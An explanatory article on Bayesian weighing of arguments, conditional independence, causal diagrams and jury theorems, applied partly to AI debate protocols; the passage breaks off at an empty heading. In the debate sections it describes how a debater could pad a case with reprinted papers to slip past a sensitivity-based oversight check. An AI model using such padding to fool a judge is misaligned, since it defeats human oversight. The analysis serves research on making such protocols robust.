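# Independent and dependent arguments in weighing pros and cons

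## How pros and cons are added up

To judge a claim by weighing pros and cons, a person lists the arguments for and against it, then compares the combined strength of the two sides. Juries, doctors and planners all do this, and people usually picture it as a pair of scales. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), linked that picture to Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. In probability theory, each argument gets a number, positive for a pro and negative for a con, and the judge (whoever combines the arguments into a verdict) adds the numbers up.

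The sum is right only if the arguments are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one argument from another. Arguments that share a source, an assumption or a method often fail this test, which can make the total badly wrong, but people seldom check. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. They observed that anyone who weighs pros and cons is in a way treating them as independent evidence. They thought this was often reasonable, for instance when choosing a car, and especially so when reading questionnaires from respondents with no connection to one another.

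### An argument as evidence

The claim at issue is the hypothesis, H, and its denial is not-H. In the simplest sense, an argument is a reason to believe or doubt H. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shadow on a chest X-ray as a reason to think that the patient has tuberculosis. To treat the shadow as evidence, the judge needs the probability of such a shadow if the patient has tuberculosis and its probability if the patient does not. The shadow is a pro if it is more probable with the disease than without it, a con if it is less probable, and irrelevant if the two probabilities are equal.

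Arguments on the same topic can fall on opposite sides. For example, smoking is a pro for a patient having lung cancer, while never having smoked is a con. An argument can also change sides. Assaad and colleagues warn that it is naive to classify each argument in isolation, because its bearing on H may change once the judge has accepted other things as true.

Often the judge has only a witness's report of an event, and the report is then the evidence. Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025), in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, stress the difference between an event and a report of it. The witness may be mistaken about what happened, and what happened may have little to do with H. Both kinds of doubt go into the two probabilities.

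Some entries on everyday lists of pros and cons do not fit this treatment. For example, "It is close to work" is a benefit of renting a flat, but it need not be evidence for any disputed claim. Good likewise separated weighing evidence about what is true from choosing the right action, which also depends on how much the outcomes matter.

### Odds, likelihood ratio and weight

The arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds on H are the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, or even odds; two thirds is 2 to 1; 90% is 9 to 1; 10% is 1 to 9. Odds of *a* to *b* equal a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The prior odds are the odds before the judge takes the argument into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

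The strength of an argument is its likelihood ratio: the probability of its evidence, E, if H is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if H is false. A pro has a likelihood ratio above 1 and a con has one below 1. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

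The vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the more familiar form of Bayes' theorem, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for not-H cancels P(E).

Juchli and colleagues consider an eyewitness who would report a burglary with probability 0.99 if one had happened and 0.02 if none had. The likelihood ratio of the report is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. If the probability of a burglary was only 1% before the witness spoke, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 49.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one third. So even a strong pro can leave H more likely false than true, because the final odds depend on the starting odds as well as the likelihood ratio.

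This is also why a judge can't simply add percentage points. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but it raises 90% only to about 96%. Good used a similar point against philosophers who proposed measuring support by the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence. A gain of 25 points takes 50% to 75%, but it also takes 75% to complete certainty, which surely requires much stronger evidence. The same gain would take 90% to 115%, which is impossible.

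Likelihood ratios multiply the odds. To get something a judge can add, one takes logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of the argument, and Bayes' rule becomes

$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \text{weight}.$$

Logarithms also make it easier to see when a pro and a con are equally strong. An argument at 4 to 1 in favour of H has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an argument at 4 to 1 against has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Their logarithms to base 10 are about +0.6 and −0.6, which add up to zero. *Impact of model choice on LR assessment* (2015), a paper on DNA evidence, recommends logarithms partly for this symmetry between prosecution and defence. Logarithms may also be easier for people to use, since *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) cites evidence that people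 combine log ratios more easily than ratios or probabilities.

Alan Turing used the method on enemy ciphers in 1941. His colleague Good, who worked with him at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, recalled telling him that it essentially applied Bayes' theorem, and Turing replied, "I suppose so". The codebreakers called a weight of one tenth on the base-10 scale a deciban. Good thought this was about the smallest weight that people can perceive. It moves even odds to about 5 to 4, or a probability of 50% to about 56%. A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 4 is about 6, and a ratio of 10 is exactly 10.

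### Several arguments at once

With more than one argument, the judge can apply the rule repeatedly, using the posterior odds after one argument as the prior odds for the next. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable on the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the evidence that the die is loaded. Any other face is only four fifths as probable on the loaded die, so each one subtracts about 1 deciban. The judge then only has to count the sixes and the other throws. Seven sixes in twenty throws favour the loaded die by about 7 to 1.

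In general, for *n* arguments with evidence E₁ to Eₙ, the additive form of Bayes' rule is

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$$

where each *w* is the weight its argument would have if it were the only one. This formula, unlike the rule for a single argument, rests on an assumption. Take two arguments. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of getting both pieces of evidence if H is true is

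$$P(E_1, E_2\mid H) = P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid H, E_1).$$

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given H *and* the first piece. Replacing it with P(E₂ | H), and doing the same for not-H, gives the plain sum. This replacement assumes independence. The assumption holds for the die because no throw affects another. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good included this condition in the theorem itself: weights add if the pieces of evidence are independent given H and also given not-H.

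A judge who can't make the replacement can still add, but has to add different numbers. In the general version, given by Juchli and colleagues, the first report gets its ordinary weight, the second gets the weight it has for someone who has already heard the first, the third gets the weight it has for someone who has heard both, and so on. This is always correct, but it takes far more work because the judge must assess every argument in light of all the earlier ones, and in practice people fall back on the plain sum.

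A plain sum of the arguments is the same in any order, so in Kovařík and Carey's model of a debate with independent evidence, each AI system does best by presenting its strongest arguments, and neither gains by speaking last. If the evidence isn't independent, the last speaker can have an advantage.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives the same formula for software that combines yes-or-no verdicts from several language models. A model that is right three times in four contributes odds of 3 to 1 for whichever answer it gives, provided the models' verdicts are independent given the true answer. This independence is hard to assume because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, such models share training data and often belong to the same families.

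### Three causal diagrams

Whether two pieces of evidence are independent usually depends on what produced them, which a causal diagram can show. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) describes a convention in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another stands for a direct effect. Three variables in a row can form three basic shapes.

**A common cause** has two arrows leading out of it, as in A ← C → B. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to it. The food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% if it is tainted and 10% if it is not, which makes 17% overall. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability that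 the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%, although neither infects the other. But for someone who already knows that the food was tainted, learning that he is ill leaves the probability that she is ill at 80%.

In a **chain** (A → B → C), A affects B and B affects C. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas level and the gas level controls the flame. The knob's position is a good clue to the flame's size, but it gives no further information about the flame once the gas level has been measured.

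**A common effect** has two arrows leading into it: A → C ← B. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells a thought experiment of Judea Pearl's in which rain and a garden sprinkler that comes on at random both wet the grass. Ordinarily, whether the sprinkler is on tells us nothing about the weather. Once we know the grass is wet, it does, because rain is the likely explanation if the sprinkler is off.

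Knowing the middle variable makes the two outer variables independent in a common cause or a chain, and dependent in a common effect. The plain sum corresponds to a common-cause diagram with H in the middle, an arrow from H to each piece of evidence, and no other links between the pieces of evidence.

### The tram line

Suppose a city is planning a tram line and wants to assess the hypothesis, H, that the line will meet its ridership forecast. The city starts from even odds on H. Its evidence consists of three favourable reports from consultants and an unfavourable survey of households along the route.

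Each report favours H at 3 to 1, meaning that a report this favourable is three times as probable if the line is going to meet its forecast as if it is not. The two probabilities might be 60% and 20%, or 75% and 25%; only their ratio matters. The survey counts against H at 4 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is one quarter. (Future passengers can't influence a report written today. An arrow from H to a report is shorthand for the facts about the city that will decide the ridership.)

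| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Report 1 | 3 | +4.8 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Report 2 | 3 | +4.8 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Report 3 | 3 | +4.8 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Household survey | 1/4 | −6.0 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

The survey is the strongest of the four arguments, but the three reports together easily outweigh it. The total is 8.3 decibans in favour, which is odds of 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%. On these figures, the city would probably build.

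An official then reads the appendices and finds that all three consultants used the same census projection of how many people will live near the line when it opens. If that projection is too high, it has pushed up all three ridership estimates. On the diagram, the projection is a common cause with an arrow to each report, alongside the arrows from H. The plain sum left it out and counted the second and third reports at the full 3 to 1, as if the first report provided no information about what they would contain. The size of the error in the 87% depends on how much of each report came from the projection and how much from the consultant's own work.

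## Independence given the truth

Each consultant's report would deserve its full 3 to 1 if the reports gave no clue to one another for someone who already knew whether the line would meet its forecast. Written out, two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth if

$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid H)$$

and

$$P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{not-}H)=P(E_1\mid \text{not-}H)\times P(E_2\mid \text{not-}H).$$

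If both equations hold, the two likelihood ratios multiply and the plain sum of the weights is correct.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence. It guarantees that two pros support H more than either does alone, since the product of two numbers above 1 is larger than both. They argue that there is no such guarantee for evidence that merely comes from different materials or theories.

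In a longer list, each argument has to be independent of all the earlier ones taken together, not just of each one separately. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three claims: the first landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two match. Any two of these claims are independent, but knowing whether they are true determines whether the third is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions*, independence also requires that the existence of a further test, before anyone knows its result, is not evidence about the earlier results. If the city commissions a second report only when it dislikes the first, the existence of a second report is evidence about what the first one concluded.

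### Why good arguments go together

A judge who does not yet know the truth should expect good arguments to be correlated, just as one actor's illness was a clue to the other's until someone knew about the food. Suppose that a tram report has a 60% chance of being favourable if the line will meet its forecast (H) and a 20% chance if it won't, and that the reports are independent given the truth. At even odds on H, each report has a 40% chance of being favourable. A favourable first report raises the probability of H to 75%, and therefore the probability of a favourable second report to 50%. The reports are correlated, but the plain sum still gives the correct likelihood ratio for the pair, 0.36/0.04, or 9. The first report makes the second more likely only by making H more likely, which the judge has already counted.

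In general, if an argument's evidence has probability *a* under H and *b* under not-H, then two arguments that are independent given the truth satisfy

$$P(E_1,E_2)-P(E_1)P(E_2)=P(H)\,P(\text{not-}H)\,(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2).$$

The right side is positive for two pros or two cons and negative for one pro and one con. It is zero only if one of the arguments has no weight or the judge is already certain about H. A rule that admitted only uncorrelated arguments would therefore exclude every useful argument after the first.

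For the same reason, the fact that two arguments often appear together is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Two restaurant critics who praise good restaurants and pan bad ones will agree most of the time, even if neither copies the other. Testing for copying requires looking at the good restaurants and the bad ones separately, and checking whether the critics tend to be wrong about the same restaurants.

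### Fitelson's definition

In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson calls two items of evidence independent with regard to a hypothesis H if neither changes how strongly the other confirms H. His account is partly inspired by the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

This test needs a measure of "how strongly", and the result depends on which measure is used. Even the tram reports in the last example fail if the measure is percentage points gained, because the first takes the city from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, and the second from 75% to 90%, a gain of only 15. They pass if the measure is weight, because each contributes 4.8 decibans. Fitelson argues that only a very small class of confirmation measures satisfies natural constraints on independent evidence.

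With weight as the measure, Fitelson's condition is slightly easier to meet than independence given the truth. Dependence between two items multiplies the probability of getting both by some factor under H, and by some factor under not-H. The correct likelihood ratio for the pair is

$$\text{LR}_1\times\text{LR}_2\times\frac{\text{factor under }H}{\text{factor under not-}H}.$$

So the plain sum is correct whenever the two factors are equal, even if neither is 1. Suppose two favourable reports arrive together with probability 45% under H, where independence would give 36%, and 5% under not-H, where independence would give 4%. Both factors are 1.25. The pair still favours H by 9 to 1, and each report still adds its full weight, although someone who knew whether H was true could learn about one report from the other.

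But this is partly luck. On the same figures, the probability that the first report is favourable and the second unfavourable is 15% whether or not H is true, so that outcome should not change the odds on H, yet the plain sum would have given 1.5 to 1. Suppose each item has some weight and only two possible outcomes. If Fitelson's condition must hold for every combination of outcomes, it is then equivalent to independence given the truth. This is because the factors for a favourable and an unfavourable second report must average 1 both under H and under not-H, and the two averages combine them in different proportions. Both averages can equal 1 only if every factor is 1. A judge who wants to know before seeing the evidence that the method will work therefore needs the stricter definition.

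### A debate with independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey assume independence given the truth in a model of AI debate, which makes the debate unusually easy to analyse. The model has a long list of features and one hidden yes-or-no fact, and the features are independent given that fact. The question is how probable the hidden fact is given all the features. Two AI systems each announce a probability, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for a fixed number of rounds. The judge can check a feature, so the debaters gain nothing by lying about it. At the end, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

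The judge adds up the weights of the features the debaters have revealed, and ignores that they chose which ones to reveal. The debater with the higher answer reveals features with positive weight, and the other reveals those with negative weight, each starting with the strongest.

For example, take a question with even prior odds, four pros worth 6, 5, 3 and 2 decibans, and three cons worth 5, 2 and 1. In a two-round debate, one side reveals the pros worth 6 and 5, and the other reveals the cons worth 5 and 2. The balance is 4 decibans in favour, a probability of 72%, whoever speaks first. Both debaters can work this out in advance, so both should announce 72%. In the more general model, the judge's final belief can depend on who speaks first, and any answer between the two possible final beliefs is optimal. With independent evidence, the two final beliefs are the same, so only one answer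 is optimal.

The 72% is too low. Someone who knew all seven arguments would have 16 decibans for and 8 against, a balance of 8, or 86%. The missing 4 decibans are the unsaid pros (3 and 2) minus the unsaid con (1). If the two sides had left equally strong evidence unsaid, there would have been no error, no matter how much they had left out.

Since the strongest arguments come first, each one also limits how strong the later ones can be. Suppose the debaters announced 80% and 40%, so the winner depends on whether the judge ends above or below 60%. With four of ten rounds to go, the judge stands at 15 decibans, or 97%, and the losing side's latest argument was worth 2 decibans, so its last four can be worth at most 8 in total. Even if they were worth that much and the other side added nothing, the judge would end at 7 decibans, or 83%, so the debate can stop early without changing the result.

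Kovařík and Carey use similar reasoning to limit the error when the number of relevant features is known. Each unmentioned feature can be worth no more than the stronger of the two sides' last arguments. In the seven-argument example, the last arguments were worth 5 and 2 decibans and three features remained, so the error could be at most 15 decibans. The actual error was 4, so the limit is rather loose, but it gets tighter as the debaters' last arguments get weaker.

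These results all depend on independence. An argument that looks weak at the start must still be weak once the others are known. Otherwise, stopping early could leave out the argument that would have decided the question.

### When no single item has any weight

Adding up the weights of separate pieces of evidence can fail completely. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise. If each switch is up half the time, regardless of the other, we learn nothing about the light from seeing one switch, but we can work out whether it is on from seeing both. Each switch has a weight of zero by itself, so a judge who adds the separate weights gets zero even after seeing both.

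Like the wet grass, the light is a common effect, in this case of the two switches. Once we know that the light is on, we can infer the position of one switch from the position of the other.

Kovařík and Carey's exclusive-or question is the same puzzle with more switches. The answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features have the value 1, and each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every feature. A debater who wants to prove the right answer must reveal them all alone, because the opponent can spend turns on something irrelevant. If there are more features than one debater has turns, the only optimal answer is 50%, though the truth is either 0 or 1.

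In another version, almost every feature is 0. The judge then becomes confident too early and keeps changing sides. With ten features that each have a 1% chance of being 1, the judge starts with a 9% probability that the number of 1s is odd. If the first feature revealed is a 1, the probability rises to 92%, and if the next is also a 1, it falls to 7%.

### Rebutting one point among many

How much a debater gains by refuting a single point also depends on how the points combine. In the original proposal for AI debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a debater need only find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, whereas competitive debating between people penalises a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. The AI rule keeps debates short because the judge can follow one disputed line instead of the whole tree of arguments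 and replies.

Irving and colleagues saw a difficulty with cases that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose a debater has ten independent pros worth 2 decibans each, for a total of 20 decibans, or odds of 100 to 1. If the opponent completely refutes one of them, 18 decibans remain, or 63 to 1, so it would be absurd to declare the opponent the winner. A ten-step mathematical proof, by contrast, fails if any one step is wrong.

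They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They thought this would need experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Stating confidence in each point separately also leaves open whether the points are independent, and ten honest claims of 2 decibans each add up to 20 decibans only if they are.

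Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, instead penalise cases that a few errors could overturn. One AI system, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims and marks each as true or false. The other, Bob, can either show that the case is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case Alice loses, or pick one sub-claim for further debate. If he picks one, Alice breaks it down in the same way, and the process repeats until a sub-claim is simple enough for a human to judge directly.

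Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice counts two thirds of the papers in favour and the claim is in fact false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from those she counted, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrongly counted one. But if she counts only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly counted paper is enough to overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

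The measure of sensitivity comes from computer science, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim is given a number, zero or more, so that the numbers in any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the numbers for all the sub-claims. It is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare one. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its number, his chance of hitting an error is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, because the numbers for the errors add up to at least 1. A proof with *n* steps has a sensitivity of *n*, since any one bad step ruins it. An exclusive-or of *n* features also has a sensitivity of *n*.

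Li and colleagues proved that Alice always wins by being honest if she is right, can answer the sub-claims correctly, and can find breakdowns with sensitivity no higher than a limit ρ. If she is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d whatever she does, where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch her with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the bottom would take almost a million judgments if each claim had 99 sub-claims. They also proved that no method that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do fundamentally better.

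The guarantee does not require the sub-claims or their errors to be independent, because it covers the worst case, where Alice puts her errors wherever they are hardest to find. But it assumes the agreed rule for combining the sub-claims is correct, and a rule that counts dependent arguments as separate ones can be wrong. Suppose Alice takes her 50 papers out of 99 and adds 48 reprints of the favourable ones. This gives her 98 out of 147, which is two thirds, and the sensitivity drops from 50 to about 4. Her case now passes the test, although nobody has done any new research. Unless the rule rejects reprints, the protocol offers no protection against this. Li and colleagues mention in their proof the extreme case where every sub-claim reduces to the same question for the human judge, so that the whole list is only one claim.

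### When not-H covers several possibilities

Even consultants with separate data, assumptions and methods can produce reports that fail the condition, because there may be more than one way for H to be false. Suppose the tram line could miss its forecast for either of two equally likely reasons. The route might bypass the places where people live. A consultant would usually notice this, so the probability of a favourable report is only 0.1. Or the city might raise fares after the opening, which consultants can't foresee, and in that case the probability is 0.5. If the line will meet its forecast, the probability is 0.6. The reports are independent given any one of these three possibilities.

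Averaged over the two ways of failing, a favourable report has probability 0.3 under not-H, so one report is worth 2 to 1. The plain sum makes two reports worth 4 to 1. But the probability of two favourable reports under not-H is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, which is 0.13, and not 0.3 squared, which is 0.09. The correct figure is 0.36/0.13, or about 2.8 to 1. The gap widens quickly as reports accumulate:

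| Favourable reports | Plain sum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 12.4 to 1 |

The first favourable report makes a bad route much less likely. If the line is going to fail anyway, the probability that fares are the reason rises from one half to five sixths. A second favourable report is therefore less surprising and is worth only about 1.4 to 1. After several favourable reports, a bad route is almost ruled out, and each new one is worth 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 to 1. In the causal diagram, the reason for failure is a further common cause of the reports, even though the consultants never shared anything.

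The same thing happens whenever a hypothesis covers two finer possibilities, the evidence is independent given each, and one of them makes every piece of evidence more probable than the other does. The formula for the harmless correlation between good arguments also applies within not-H, where the correlation distorts the plain sum. With the tram figures it gives ½ × ½ × (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.04, exactly the difference between 0.13 and 0.09. H can also be a mixture, which makes the pros worth more than the plain sum. But not-H is usually the bigger problem, because a claim often gives a fairly definite account of how the evidence came about, while its denial leaves open every other account.

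The problem is worse when a rival explanation predicts the evidence as well as H does. If the probability of a favourable report under the fares explanation were 0.6, the same as under H, no number of favourable reports could together favour H by more than 2 to 1. If it were 0.7, one report would still be a pro, worth 1.5 to 1, but five together would count slightly against H.

Adding an unsupported detail to a claim creates such a rival. Suppose the city changes H to "the line will meet its forecast and open on time", and the reports give no evidence about the opening date. Not-H now includes the possibility that the line meets its forecast but opens late, and favourable reports are just as probable in that case as they are under H. Suppose also that the two parts of the claim are independent and each has a probability of 50%, so H starts at 25%, and that a favourable report again has a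 probability of 60% if the line meets its forecast and 20% if it doesn't. One report then favours H by 1.8 to 1, and the plain sum of three takes H to 66%, but the correct figure is 48%. No number of reports can take H above 50%, because they don't change the probability that the line opens on time.

A judge with three or more rival hypotheses could add up weights for every hypothesis by assuming that the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its denial, but these assumptions leave almost no weights to add. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan argued that they would prevent the evidence from changing any of the probabilities. Glymour (1985), in *Independence assumptions and Bayesian updating*, found a counterexample in which one item of evidence was incompatible with all the hypotheses except one. But Johnson, in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*,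 showed that most of the original result still holds by proving that at most one item of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

The judge can split not-H into possibilities fine enough that the evidence is independent given each one, and keep a separate total for H against each of these rivals. Enough evidence will then bring H close to certainty if H makes every item more probable than each rival does, by at least some fixed margin. It isn't enough for H to make each item more probable than the rivals do on average. This can be a lot of work for a claim with several parts, since each part may be true or false. A claim with ten parts has 1,024 combinations, and all but one of them belong to not-H.

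## Shared causes: source, assumption and mechanism

The census projection behind the three tram reports is a common cause that the plain sum leaves out. Reichenbach, who devised the example of the touring theatre troupe, held in a book published in 1956 that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle requires that the two events be independent both when the cause is present and when it is absent, and that the cause make each of them more probable. Tainted food meets these conditions for the two actors' illnesses. Together the conditions imply that the events are correlated, which is why the cause counts as an explanation of the correlation.

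The principle lets us infer a kind of cause from a regular correlation, but not the particular cause of a single coincidence. If both actors are ill on a given night, there is an 88% probability that the food was tainted and a 12% probability that they fell ill together by chance.

Two events can have several common causes, and holding one of them fixed leaves the events correlated through the rest. The plain sum has this problem because it holds only the truth of H fixed. Events can also stay correlated when the cause is described too vaguely. Suppose we know only that the census projection was too high. The error could be 2% or 40%, so one consultant's optimistic report still makes the next more likely to be optimistic, because it suggests that the error was large.

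Things can also rise together without a common cause. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the sea is high. One reply is that successive years in a long trend are not independent samples, so the match isn't the kind of correlation Reichenbach meant. Either way, a judge shouldn't merge two arguments just because the figures behind them move together.

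### Four kinds of independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, used causal diagrams to work out when people's opinions on a factual question are independent. Their main example is a jury, where the truth is whether the defendant is guilty. They distinguished four independence conditions by what we hold fixed: nothing, the truth, all the common causes of the opinions, or the truth and all the common causes.

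Competent jurors' opinions are usually correlated when nothing is held fixed, just as good arguments are. The theory of juries usually assumes that the opinions are independent given the truth, as the plain sum does for arguments. This assumption fails if sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's opinion of "innocent" is evidence that the day is sunny, and so that the next juror will say "innocent" too. The weather affects every opinion, so the opinions are independent only if we hold both the truth and the weather fixed.

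Provided that no opinion influences another, these are the diagrams that guarantee each condition:

| What we hold fixed | When the opinions are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If they have no common cause |
| The truth | If the truth is their only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| The truth and all common causes | Always, unless the truth is a joint effect of different opinions or of their separate causes |

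Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the exception at the end of the table with two conspirators. An intelligence agency knows that the two will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. It has one agent watching each house, and the agents can't talk to each other. Whether the conspirators meet is an effect of the two departures, not a cause of what the agents see. Before we know whether there is a meeting, one agent's opinion is no clue to the other's. But suppose we know that there is no meeting and that one agent expects one. That agent must have seen a conspirator leave, so the other conspirator stayed at home, and the other agent expects no meeting. Knowing that there is no meeting has made the agents' opinions dependent, just as knowing that the grass was wet linked the rain to the sprinkler.

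Suppose that each conspirator leaves home half the time, regardless of the other, and that each agent predicts a meeting exactly when the conspirator they are watching leaves. The agents' opinions are then unconditionally independent, but their successes are not. Each agent is right three quarters of the time, so if their successes were independent, both would be right 9 times in 16. Both are right only half the time. The agency also can't combine the sightings as if they were independent evidence. Each sighting alone favours a meeting by 3 to 1, so this would give 9 to 1 for the pair, but the two together make the meeting certain.

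In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's cases, the jurors in a murder trial learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase influenced both the jurors' opinions and whether there was a murder, since it made poisoning easier. Guilt does not directly influence any opinion. The opinions are independent given the purchase, but anyone who wants to know how often the jurors are right has to hold guilt fixed too. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore based their own theorem on independence given both.

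### How accurate a large majority can be

The classical jury theorem, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, assumes that jurors are independent given the truth and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the jury grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem allows for shared circumstances that mislead everyone. In their example, a team of doctors must say whether a woman is pregnant after a test has given a rare false negative. Adding more doctors will only produce more wrong answers. The theorem assumes that each problem is either easy, meaning every juror has some probability *p* above one half of being right, or hard, meaning that probability is 1 − *p*. The jurors are independent given the truth and all their common causes. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right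 on easy problems and almost certain to be wrong on hard ones. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy.

For example, if *p* is 0.7 and 80% of problems are easy, one juror is right 62% of the time and a majority of three is right 67% of the time. A huge jury is right 80% of the time, and adding more jurors doesn't help. Someone who knew only the 62% figure and assumed that the jurors were independent given the truth would expect the huge jury to be almost infallible.

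Larger juries do better in this theorem as long as more problems are easy than hard, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this depends on the symmetry between *p* and 1 − *p*. Suppose that 60% of problems are easy, and that each juror is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on hard ones. A single juror is then right 79% of the time and a huge jury only 60%, because majority voting turns a slight tendency to err on the hard problems into near-certain error.

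*Jury Theorems*, a later review by Dietrich and Spiekermann, explains that no single choice of what to hold fixed makes both of the classical theorem's assumptions, competence and independence, plausible. Across all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but they aren't independent. Within one fixed set of circumstances they may be independent, but there is no reason to think them competent. For example, if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security video, most jurors will get it wrong.

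### From opinions to arguments

An argument for or against H can be compared to a juror's vote, and the census projection to the weather. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) also models the arguments behind people's opinions. Each argument is a source of evidence, the arguments are independent given the truth, and each person adds up the ones they know. People's opinions are dependent because they know some of the same arguments. Suppose that two people know a pro worth 2 decibans, one of them also knows a con worth 1, and a third person knows only a con worth 3. The three arguments add up to 2 decibans against H, but the vote is two to one in favour because two of the voters know the pro, so it counts twice.

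Counting each argument once, however many people repeat it, would solve this problem if arguments were independent given the truth. The tram reports are not, so counting each one once still leaves the same problem among the reports themselves.

The comparison with jurors is imperfect in other ways too. People often write an argument in reply to an earlier one, whereas the jurors in these theorems don't influence one another. A rebuttal exists only because of the pro it attacks. Two arguments can also be partly the same argument, whereas jurors are separate people. If one report finds that at least 20,000 people live near the line and another finds that at least 15,000 do, the findings are correlated because the first implies the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example of a randomly thrown dart that lands in a small circle and therefore also in the larger circle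 around it. That correlation doesn't need an earlier cause to explain it, so Reichenbach's principle seems to need a restriction to distinct events.

Arguments about the future often resemble the conspirators' departures. Suppose H is the claim that the tram will open on time, which requires both funding for the depot and enough drivers. One report concerns the funding and another concerns the drivers. Because the causal arrows run from the funding and the drivers to H, the two reports can be unconditionally independent but dependent given whether H is true.

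A majority vote gives every juror the same say, while a judge can give arguments different weights and end with a probability. The share of easy problems is therefore not the limit on a sum of weights. What carries over is the method of holding fixed both the truth and the shared cause. If the shared cause C has possible states *c*, and the arguments are independent given H and *c*, then

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid H)=\sum_c P(c\mid H)\,P(E_1\mid H,c)\cdots P(E_n\mid H,c),$$

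and likewise for not-H. The judge multiplies the probabilities within each state of the shared cause, and only then averages over the states. The plain sum does this in the wrong order, because it averages each argument over the states separately and then multiplies. It was the same mistake that made ten favourable reports look worth 1,024 to 1 when not-H covered both a bad route and a rise in fares.

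### A common source

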